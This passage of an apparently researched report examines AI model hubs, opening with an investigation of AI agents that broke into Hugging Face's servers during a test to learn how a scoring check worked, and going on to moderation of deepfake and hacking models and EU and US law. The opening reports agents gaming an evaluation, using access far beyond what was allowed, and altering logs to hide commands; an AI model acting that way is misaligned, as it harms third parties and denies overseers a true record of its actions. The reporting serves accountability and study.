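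Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. The agents did reach some solutions, but the later investigation is better evidence of their motive because it drew on so much of their reasoning. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were trying to fool. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

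The investigation has limits. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the records examined, agents had also altered parts to hide commands they had run, though all the alterations that the researchers saw were small.

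### What the agents changed and how Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. This was the most important result for users, because an altered copy of a popular model could have spread to many people. A file scanner might have missed such a change, since altered weights need not contain any code.

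The agents read and copied private material. Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to extracts that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of challenge solutions in five datasets. They also saw some operational records of searches. OpenAI says the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

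The agents started their own programs on Hugging Face's servers and edited one of its private code repositories. They proposed adding the edit to the main version, but nobody accepted the proposal. They also used public datasets on the site to pass commands to the servers they controlled and to store stolen data.

Hugging Face fixed both flaws that had allowed the attack on its servers through the dataset, as the security company Elastic also notes. It rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on which programs can run on its systems. The attack took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

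## How hubs decide which models to remove or restrict

A malware scanner looks for files that harm the person who opens them. A model can pass every scan and still help its user harm someone else, for instance by turning a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude. Hubs have rules against some of these models, but they seem to judge a model mostly by its uploader's description, and they often act only after a journalist or researcher complains.

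### Why the file does not settle the question

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to moderate because they are both stored content and tools. A model can memorise parts of its training data, which users can extract with the right prompt. For example, researchers showed that GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a model has memorised illegal material, hosting it is much like hosting a compressed copy of that material, but moderators can't tell what a model contains by reading its weights. As a tool, a model can also produce things that were never in its training data, such as a real person's voice saying words they never said.

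A model can have many uses. For example, an adapter trained on photographs of an actress can produce fan art, satire or pornography with the same weights.

A hub could judge a model by what the uploader intended, what people have done with it, or what they are likely to do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check because a moderator can read the model's name and description, but an uploader can hide them by choosing a different name. To learn about actual misuse, the hub would have to monitor how people use the model elsewhere, and to predict misuse it would need experts in each kind of harm.

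### What a hub can do about a model

Hubs have several options short of deleting a model. Most of the milder ones below come from Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, published in 2023. From mildest to most severe, a hub can:

1. Label the model. Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of the page, which visitors can click past. Other users can propose the tag, but the uploader has to accept it.
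2. Hide it from trending lists and feeds. Anyone with a link can still download it.
3. Gate it, so that people must accept terms or gain approval first.
4. Disable it. The page may stay up, but nobody can download the files.
5. Delete the repository.
6. Suspend or close the uploader's account, which also stops further uploads from it.

When a model has both a research use and an obvious misuse, a hub can ask the uploader to gate it as a compromise. On Hugging Face, the person whose upload caused the complaint then normally decides who gets access. Hugging Face also doesn't verify the contact details users provide, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that gating may be closer to "friction theatre" than to real prevention.

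Hubs can set a stricter gate. When Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list Meta supplied. This kind of gate requires a developer with the staff and motivation to check applicants.

### Hugging Face's rules and procedure

In 2021, Hugging Face's terms did little more than require content to be lawful and not misleading, and allow the company to remove anything that concerned it. The company published a content policy in August 2022 but did not add specific rules for models until June 2023. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face called consent a core value and said it preferred to let users and uploaders resolve conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

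ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the current policy in August 2026. The policy bears the date 10 April 2025. It lists "Restricted Content", which is subject to immediate action. The list includes:

- all sexual content involving minors
- sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent
- content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them
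- content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

Before uploading a model to Hugging Face, users must take steps to minimise the risk that others could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances.

The rule on unauthorised access depends on a model's intended purpose, so it allows a general coding model that happens to be good at hacking but prohibits a weaker model made for break-ins. The rule on sexual content is harder to apply to models because an adapter contains no pictures. Moderators have to decide whether a file that can produce sexual pictures counts as "sexual content" even if nobody has used it yet.

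People who object to a model can click "Report the repository", choose a reason and describe the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion on the model's page. The company asks the uploader to respond, and its staff can join the discussion and take any of the steps above. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to Hugging Face by email and then, under European Union law, take the dispute to a certified outside body. ConductAtlas notes that the policy sets no deadline for resolving complaints.

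Copyright complaints follow a separate procedure. If the uploader files a valid objection to a removal request, the person who made the request has 14 US business days to take legal action.

Public discussion works well for disputes over a missing licence or a biased model, but poorly for a complaint from a woman who discovers an adapter trained on her face. She would have to draw attention to the model on a page anyone can read, unless she knew that Hugging Face also accepts reports by email.

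### How Civitai and GitHub compare

Civitai's rules on real people used to apply mainly to images on its site. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) points out that this left a loophole that let uploaders offer a model of a real person as long as the sample pictures were not suggestive. GitHub forbids projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest" making sexually explicit media of people without their consent.

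| | Hugging Face | Civitai | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of real people | Bans sexual content made without consent | Allowed them until May 2025, then banned them | Bans projects for making sexual content without consent |
| Evidence considered | The model's origin, how its developer handles it and how people use it | Sample images, and whether the uploader marked the model as a real person | How the project is configured, marketed and documented, and what it links to |
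| Milder measures | Label, lower visibility, gate | Account needed to see some adult material | Has required users to log in to download one face-swapping tool |
| Complaints | Public report or email | Requests from people who want their likeness removed | User reports and formal takedown requests |

GitHub's rule is the clearest of the three because it covers tools as well as content and lets moderators consider evidence other than the project's name. But a clear rule doesn't guarantee enforcement. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that made fake nudes from photographs of women, withdrew it after a public outcry. Other people put copies on GitHub, which removed them after users complained. Gorwa and Veale still found several copies there in autumn 2023.

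### GPT-4chan and the singing president

Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face in 2022. He had trained the model on posts from a message board and then used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Several prominent AI researchers called the experiment unethical. A graduate student tried the model's online demo four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

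Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added clearer warnings and switched off the demo and the one-click installation. Staff later blocked access completely, explaining that they could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

GPT-4chan was an easy case in some respects, because Kilcher had publicised both the model's purpose and its misuse. One user still objected that "a model is a tool". Researchers could use the model to study toxic speech, for example, and blocking it made that harder. Hugging Face had no written policy that covered the model, and wrote its rules only after making the decision.

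In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that seems to have let people make audio of China's president, Xi Jinping, singing. The company said it did so because the licence of the underlying software prohibited political activities. It at first redacted the removal request it had published. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, it restored part of the text and said the rights holder had made the request. It is unclear whether Chinese officials were involved.

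This was a worse decision than the one on GPT-4chan. Many countries protect satire of a head of state, and the only stated objection to the model was that it broke an unusual clause in someone else's licence. Hugging Face lets uploaders use any licence they like, so if it enforces them all, it will have to apply whatever restrictions uploaders invent. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar software in 2021, but GitHub apparently refused to remove it worldwide.

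### Civitai's models of real people

Civitai opened in November 2022 with almost no moderation. Hawkins and colleagues report that by the end of 2024 it had 34,439 models tagged "celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total. At least 80% of these models were LoRA adapters. According to guides, someone could train such an adapter with 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

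These figures don't show how many people made pornography. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% were tagged "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid such tags.

Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at popular versions of the Stable Diffusion and Flux image models on both hubs. About 96% of the models of identifiable people depicted women.

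| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Models examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Models of identifiable people | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Downloads of those models | 78,000 in a month | 1.48 million in total |

Hugging Face had far fewer of these models, but the difference in downloads was smaller than it appears in the table. Between Flux's release in August 2024 and the end of the year, users downloaded Flux models of real people from Civitai about 722,000 times, or roughly 144,000 times a month. They downloaded such models from Hugging Face 76,000 times in one month, more than half as many, though automated requests may have inflated that count.

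Pressure from payment processors eventually led Civitai to announce a ban on all models of real people in May 2025. Civitai sells its users a site currency called Buzz, so it needs to accept card payments. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the processors did not want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

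The threat worked because it affected Civitai's own income. Uploaders had little money at stake, since tips for the "celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted totaled about $1,500. But a payment company doesn't have to publish its reasons or hear appeals, and the ban also covered models with a plausible lawful use. For example, two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well want to use them for satire.

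Civitai gave uploaders a short time before removing their models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies and upload them to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that could do this in batches. In July 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models there. They had names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name would not reveal them. People found them through a separate website by entering a model's old name, old link or hash, a code calculated from the file's contents.

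Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find the copies, since Wagner and Cetinic had a list of them. This would catch only exact copies, because changing a file even slightly gives it a different hash. But altering the files would also make them harder to find through the website's hash search. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it planned to moderate the models.

404 Media also found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues report that an earlier version banned content published without the consent of the people represented in it. If the company dropped that rule, such models became harder to remove unless their sexual purpose was obvious.

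### Sexual deepfake tools on Hugging Face

Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, published about a week after 404 Media's report, describes many files with an obvious pornographic purpose. Dozens of adapters had explicit filenames or came with instructions to use them with image generators made for pornography. One imitated an actress as a teenager, and Hugging Face had hosted it for almost five months.

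Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links to models. By 24 July 2025 the company had removed only some of them and had not banned the main uploaders. A spokeswoman said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the rules, and asked people to report any they knew of. She did not say whether the company searched for such models itself.

In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported on an account with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent figures in and around American politics. Tools on the site targeted people including sitting members of Congress and a senior judge. By then, Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage actress. Most of the uploaders from the previous year still had accounts, although the company had removed some or all of their files. Transformer again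 sent Hugging Face a list of links but received no reply before publication.

A simple text search could have found many of the models, because their filenames included the names of both the target and the pornographic generator. The difficulty of judging a tool with many uses therefore does not explain these failures. Hugging Face would still have needed someone to review the search results, but that is a much smaller job than testing every image model on the site.

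### Apps that run on the hub's servers

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small apps that let people use a model in a web browser. Many run on the company's own computers, so it can end users' access by shutting down the app, whereas people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined popular Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates online platforms. They used a language model to read the code of Spaces that generate images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output for sexual content, and none checked the user's request. They then gave nine leading image-editing models one plain request to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

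To learn what people wanted from such apps, they put up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests:

- 73% were sexual.
- Of the sexual requests, 83% asked the app to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the picture. That is about 60% of all requests.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, involved a minor.

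Recognisable people were the subjects of only 3.6% of requests, so rules about celebrities would not protect most of the people in these pictures. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were real. They consider 73% a low estimate for apps of this kind because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. But the figure is a poor guide to Hugging Face's users in general. People whose requests other services refuse have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space than people who want to remove a background, which many ordinary programs can do.

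AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a web page for the project, reports that in August the group built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can produce such images. Hugging Face could run similar tests on its most popular apps to find out what they can do, regardless of what their uploaders have called them.

### The model marketed for cyberattacks

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker reported in November that the same uploader still had several other models on the site with their safeguards removed. One of them, a gated model, was also based on GLM-5.3.

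Hugging Face left other uploaders' models up even though they were also advertised for attacks. One model's makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware and programs that secretly record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first model.

The policy gives a reason for treating some of these models differently. Thousands of models on the hub lack safeguards, and someone who removes a model's refusals hasn't necessarily designed it to break into computers. But that doesn't explain why Hugging Face left up a model advertised for making ransomware. It may have acted on a complaint about one model and received none about the others, or been slow to review them.

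If the company removes models mainly because of their names, uploaders will learn to choose blander ones. For hacking models, testing what the most capable ones can do would make more sense. Testing would be expensive, but few models would need it, because few uploads start from a base model as capable as GLM-5.3.

### Whether removal just moves models elsewhere

Civitai's ban is the best evidence that removed models move to other sites. The copies 404 Media found on Hugging Face amount to at most about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted. Others may have been on Hugging Face under names the reporter did not find, on other sites, or on people's own computers. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading every celebrity model on a list of favourites. Civitai later introduced a private storage service that lets users keep models after the site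 deletes them.

But a copy with a meaningless name is harder to use than the original. Civitai showed sample pictures and let people browse by tag, whereas after the ban, people had to know that the separate index existed. This would hardly stop a determined user, but it probably stops some people who act on impulse. Switching off a Space has a stronger effect, because its users may not own a computer that can run the model.

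Banning prolific uploaders could also help. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "celebrity" models to Civitai, about half (1,397) had uploaded only one each. The rest had uploaded 96% of the models, including one person who had uploaded 975. Banned users can open new accounts, but they would lose their followers and have to upload everything again. Hugging Face's practice of removing files but leaving the accounts open therefore seems a mistake.

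Firm enforcement can keep a type of model off a hub. Civitai has said it blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site meant to produce realistic pictures of children. People could still have used ordinary models or other sites to make such pictures, so this doesn't show that fewer people made them.

These studies support the claim that removal makes models harder to find, although some reappear. None of them measures how many harmful images people made before and after a removal. The evidence is enough to justify removing models made for sexual deepfakes of real people, because those models have little legitimate use. It is weaker support for removing a model that many people use for good reasons.

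### Who should judge research

Some researchers object that hub staff are badly placed to decide what counts as legitimate research. GitHub faced this problem in 2021, when it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email software. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and many were angry, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. After consulting its users, GitHub adopted a narrower rule aimed mainly at attackers who use its servers to deliver malware.

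That rule protects research well, but it would do little against a hacking model. People run these models on their own computers, so the hub would rarely be part of the attack.

The objection is strongest when a hub has to predict misuse, and much weaker when an uploader has announced a harmful purpose or a model sexualises a real person without their consent. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. A researcher with willing participants could provide that evidence, and moderators would not have to assess the research itself.

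A hub could disable public downloads of models that are useful to both researchers and criminals, and let an independent panel decide which applicants get access. The panel should publish its reasons where possible. Otherwise outsiders could not tell a safety decision from one made to please a government or an important customer.

### What hubs publish about moderation

Hugging Face keeps a public collection of the takedown requests it receives from governments and companies. Gorwa and Veale counted ten requests there in November 2023. The collection doesn't account for every removal, because it contained no request for a second model removed alongside the singing model. GitHub publishes the full text of the requests it receives. Civitai's figures on child abuse material cover its blocked uploads and the roughly five to ten models it removed each month.

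Requests from governments and companies are only part of moderation. Reports by ordinary users appear in Hugging Face discussions, so a researcher could try to count them, but emailed reports are private. Gorwa and Veale also note that outsiders can't easily tell how often the company lowers a model's visibility. Useful statistics would include the number of reports of each kind, how long staff took to act, how many decisions they reversed, and how often a removed file came back.

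A hub could help show whether removals reduce use by comparing a model's downloads before its removal with those of any copies that appeared later. The study of Hugging Face's download logs by Longpre and colleagues could not make this comparison because it left out removed models.

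## What the law asks of small developers, modifiers and hubs

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for AI models on the company that first publishes a model. People who modify the model seldom take on those duties, and hubs fall mainly under general rules for websites that store other people's content. California and New York regulate only developers of models larger than most smaller companies can afford to train. In July 2026, American officials and companies began arguing over whether to restrict open-weight models, especially Chinese ones.

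### Developers' duties in the EU

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently. Because no simple test for this exists, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, as a stand-in. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

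Even a small model can pass this threshold. One model in the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but passes because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ operations. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls just short because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model that can only play chess is outside the rules, however much computing its training took. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

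The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the basic duties, some of which do not apply to open-source models:

| Duty | Does it apply to an open-source model? |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into products | No |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
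| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

The last two duties remain because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. Most open-weight developers also disclose less about their data than about anything else, so the exemption leaves them with the duty they are least used to fulfilling.

A developer qualifies for the exemption only if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The developer doesn't have to publish its training code or data, so the Act's standard for open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. The Commission allows narrow, proportionate safety restrictions. It does not accept non-commercial licences or terms that require larger users to get a separate licence, so Kimi K3 doesn't seem to qualify.

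The developer must not charge for the model either. It can sell optional services such as support, so Reflection could charge for hosting Beam without losing the exemption. The Commission also treats a demand for personal data like a demand for payment, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security. So a company that gates its weights to build a mailing list of potential customers could lose the exemption.

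These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

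The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model from the market, though for an open-weight model this would stop only official downloads.

### The systemic-risk threshold

Developers have further duties if their model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. They must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. None of the open-source exemptions apply to these models.

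The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it is as capable or influential as the most advanced ones. A model trained with less computation could therefore come under the stricter rules if it had unusual hacking skills.

These duties last for the model's whole life, but an open-weight developer has to do most of the work before release, while it still controls the weights.

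In April, Bertuzzi (2026) warned in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which was based on 2023 technology. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found that it had not committed to a change. The amendments the EU adopted in July keep the threshold at 10²⁵.

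### An estimate for Beam

Reflection's Beam shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell which rules apply. The usual estimate for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters every time, so Beam's 23 billion active parameters are a better figure than its total:

6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

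This is a third of the systemic-risk threshold. But the Commission also counts later training that improves a model's abilities. 褚 (2026), in *海外开源模型重新提速*, reports that Beam's reinforcement learning ran on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks. For such cases, the Commission's guidelines offer a second formula:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. The estimates below assume a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, roughly what a GB300 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. At 100% utilisation, four weeks of reinforcement learning would take 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Reflection has not published its real utilisation, so these totals are estimates, not measurements:

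| Assumed utilisation | Reinforcement learning | Total with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 9.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 20% | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

Beam would cross the threshold at a utilisation of just under 11%. As a rough comparison, pretraining took about 4 million chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 9% on the same assumptions. At 9%, reinforcement learning would bring the total to about 9 × 10²⁴, slightly below the threshold. The Commission allows developers' estimates to be wrong by up to 30%, a margin wide enough to put Beam on either side of the threshold.

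The answer also depends on what the chips were doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts at tasks, which usually runs chips well below their peak speed. The Commission counts the computing a model uses to generate private training data, including attempts the developer later discards. It doesn't count evaluations, failed experiments or the training of separate models that grade the answers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the computing counts, though Reflection can work it out from its own records.

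If Beam did cross the threshold, Reflection would have had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it would. The company could then argue that Beam is not among the most advanced models, and Beam's weak scores on recent tests would easily support that argument. Safeguards that make the model safer would not be grounds for removing it from the category. The stricter duties would apply until the Commission accepted the company's argument.

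Other smaller developers' models fall on both sides of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 3,800 chips, according to 褚. At the same assumed peak speed, about two months of training on those chips would pass the threshold at roughly 20% utilisation. Arcee's Trinity Large would have needed nearly 70% utilisation to pass it, which is unrealistic.

### Relief for small firms

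The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July 2026. The changes help small firms mainly when they build "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Those firms can use a simpler form for technical documentation, and the main high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 or, for AI in regulated products, August 2028.

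Some of this relief now extends to "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 employees and meet a limit on either turnover or assets. Valuation isn't a criterion, so Reflection, which is valued at $25 billion but has around 230 staff and little publicly known revenue, might even count as a small or medium-sized enterprise.

The amendments don't reduce the duties for general-purpose models, and small developers of these models don't get the lower maximum fine that applies to most breaches of the high-risk rules. For those breaches, a small or mid-cap company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower. For breaches of the model rules, the maximum is whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 million would risk at most €600,000 under the high-risk rules and €15 million under the model rules. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate,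 so it would be unlikely to demand the full amount, but a small model developer has much less certainty about how large a fine could be.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report on each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

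New York's RAISE Act originally had different criteria. The amended version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Beam falls outside both laws. Even at 100% utilisation, the estimate above gives a total of about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the compute threshold. Arcee and Ai2 are further below it, and most smaller developers would also fall below the revenue threshold.

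Lawmakers had a good reason to spare small companies the cost of compliance, but neither compute nor revenue measures how dangerous a model is. A company with no revenue can publish a model that helps people break into computers, and doing so takes less compute each year as training methods improve. The revenue limit is especially hard to justify for open weights, since the number of people who use a free model has little to do with what its developer earns.

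### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places the legal duties for a model on its "provider", normally the company that developed it and first put it on the EU market. Someone who uploads an exact copy doesn't become a new provider. Someone who modifies the model can become one, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To judge this, the Commission's guidelines suggest checking whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

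If we take Beam's pretraining figure as its original compute, the one-third threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the whole model on one billion tokens would take 6 × 23 billion × 1 billion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is about one eight-thousandth of the threshold. To reach it, a modifier would need about 8 trillion tokens, far more than anyone uses to teach a model a company's writing style or a new kind of document.

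Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and its data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties as well.

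Cursor is one of the few companies that have probably crossed the threshold. It said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5's, or nine times the threshold. By offering Composer 2 in the EU, Cursor would have become its provider, and it could not claim the open-source exemption because it keeps the model's weights private.

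The rule works badly for merged models. Someone can average the weights of two large models in a few minutes, without any training. The Commission estimates a merged model's total compute by adding up the compute used to train each of its parents. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the person who merged them would have used almost no compute, so they would not become a provider under the one-third test. The guidelines leave it unclear who, if anyone, would then be responsible for the merged model.

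### Whether compute is the right measure

Compute is a poor guide to the effect of removing safeguards, because a modifier can remove them while staying far below the one-third threshold. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, which would buy 2,200 chip-hours at an assumed price of $2 each. For comparison, Reflection used about 4 million chip-hours to pretrain Beam, and a third of that amount is about 600 times what Anthropic needed.

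The best defence of the rule is that people can apply it. A hobbyist can estimate the computing used for a fine-tune in a minute, whereas testing whether the result is more dangerous takes expertise and money. If every fine-tune could make its author a provider, many people would stop publishing harmless ones. The Commission also uses a proportion instead of a fixed amount wherever it can, because it wants to treat models of different sizes equally.

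The Commission has some room to treat modifiers as providers even below the one-third threshold. Its guidelines call that figure "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model, including its systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing a powerful model's safeguards is such a change. But its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Someone who relied on that answer would have reason to complain if the Commission then fined them over a small fine-tune.

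Responsibility for the risk from tampering that takes little compute currently falls mostly on the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the Commission expects developers to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. A developer of a systemic-risk model should therefore assume that people will remove its refusals, and test the model in that state. The Act doesn't require anyone to do this for a model trained with less than 10²⁵ operations unless the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model.

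A better rule would probably keep the compute test for ordinary modifications and add a separate test for people who deliberately remove safeguards from the most capable models. Regulators could look at what the modifier did and how they advertised the result. Regulators would still need an exception for researchers and some way to identify anonymous uploaders.

### What hubs owe under EU law

Hosting a model does not make a hub its provider. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, a company that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the model's provider. Hugging Face would be the provider of models it develops, but not of the millions that others have uploaded.

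A hub's main duties come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers companies that store content for their users. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it. The EU can't require a host to monitor everything it stores. A host also doesn't lose its protection from liability by voluntarily searching for illegal content.

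Suppose a woman finds an app on a hub that makes fake nudes from photographs of her:

1. **She reports it.** The hub must offer an easy electronic way to do this. If her notice explains the problem and gives the app's exact address, and the illegality is clear without detailed legal analysis, the hub now counts as knowing about it.
2. **The hub decides.** It must handle the notice promptly and carefully, and tell her the result.
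3. **The uploader learns why.** If the hub removes the app, it must normally give the uploader its reasons.
4. **Either side objects.** Larger hubs must review complaints about their decisions free of charge, and either person can take the dispute to a certified outside body.

Larger hubs must also suspend users who frequently upload clearly illegal content, after a warning. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from several of these duties but must still accept notices. The strictest rules, which include annual assessments of the risks a service creates, apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million registered users worldwide, so it is probably well below that threshold, although the monthly count must also include visitors without accounts.

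The Digital Services Act sets out what a hub must do about illegal content, but other laws determine what is illegal. A model without safeguards is not illegal in itself, so a notice about one would not usually oblige Hugging Face to act.

### Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has barred companies from putting an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general system if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes, and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

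Most of the image apps that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined seem at risk under this rule, since hardly any checked their output for sexual content. The European Parliament and Council explain the ban and list measures developers could take, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Users of a downloaded model can leave out the filters, so an open-weight developer would have to rely more on the first two measures.

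The ban is harder to apply to separate model files because it covers AI systems, and under the Act a model normally becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. An app on Hugging Face is clearly a system, but an adapter trained on an actress's face may not be. A hobbyist who shares such an adapter for free might also argue that this isn't commercial activity, which is part of the Act's definition of supplying a product.

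It is also unclear whether loading someone else's adapter counts as a "significant technical modification", which matters to companies such as Black Forest Labs. If it doesn't, the developer of an ordinary image model may have to guard against what thousands of adapters can make it do. If it does, the developer has a good defence, but the ban may not cover the adapters either. The lawmakers say that a developer's duties over reported misuse depend on how it released the system, and they mention open-source releases. They evidently expected the law to cover open releases, but didn't say how a developer should correct copies it no longer controls.

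American federal law deals mainly with images. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. Since May 2026, sites that mainly carry users' content must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This could apply to a sample picture on a model's page, but an adapter is not a picture. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a site from lawsuits over what its users post, though not from federal criminal law.

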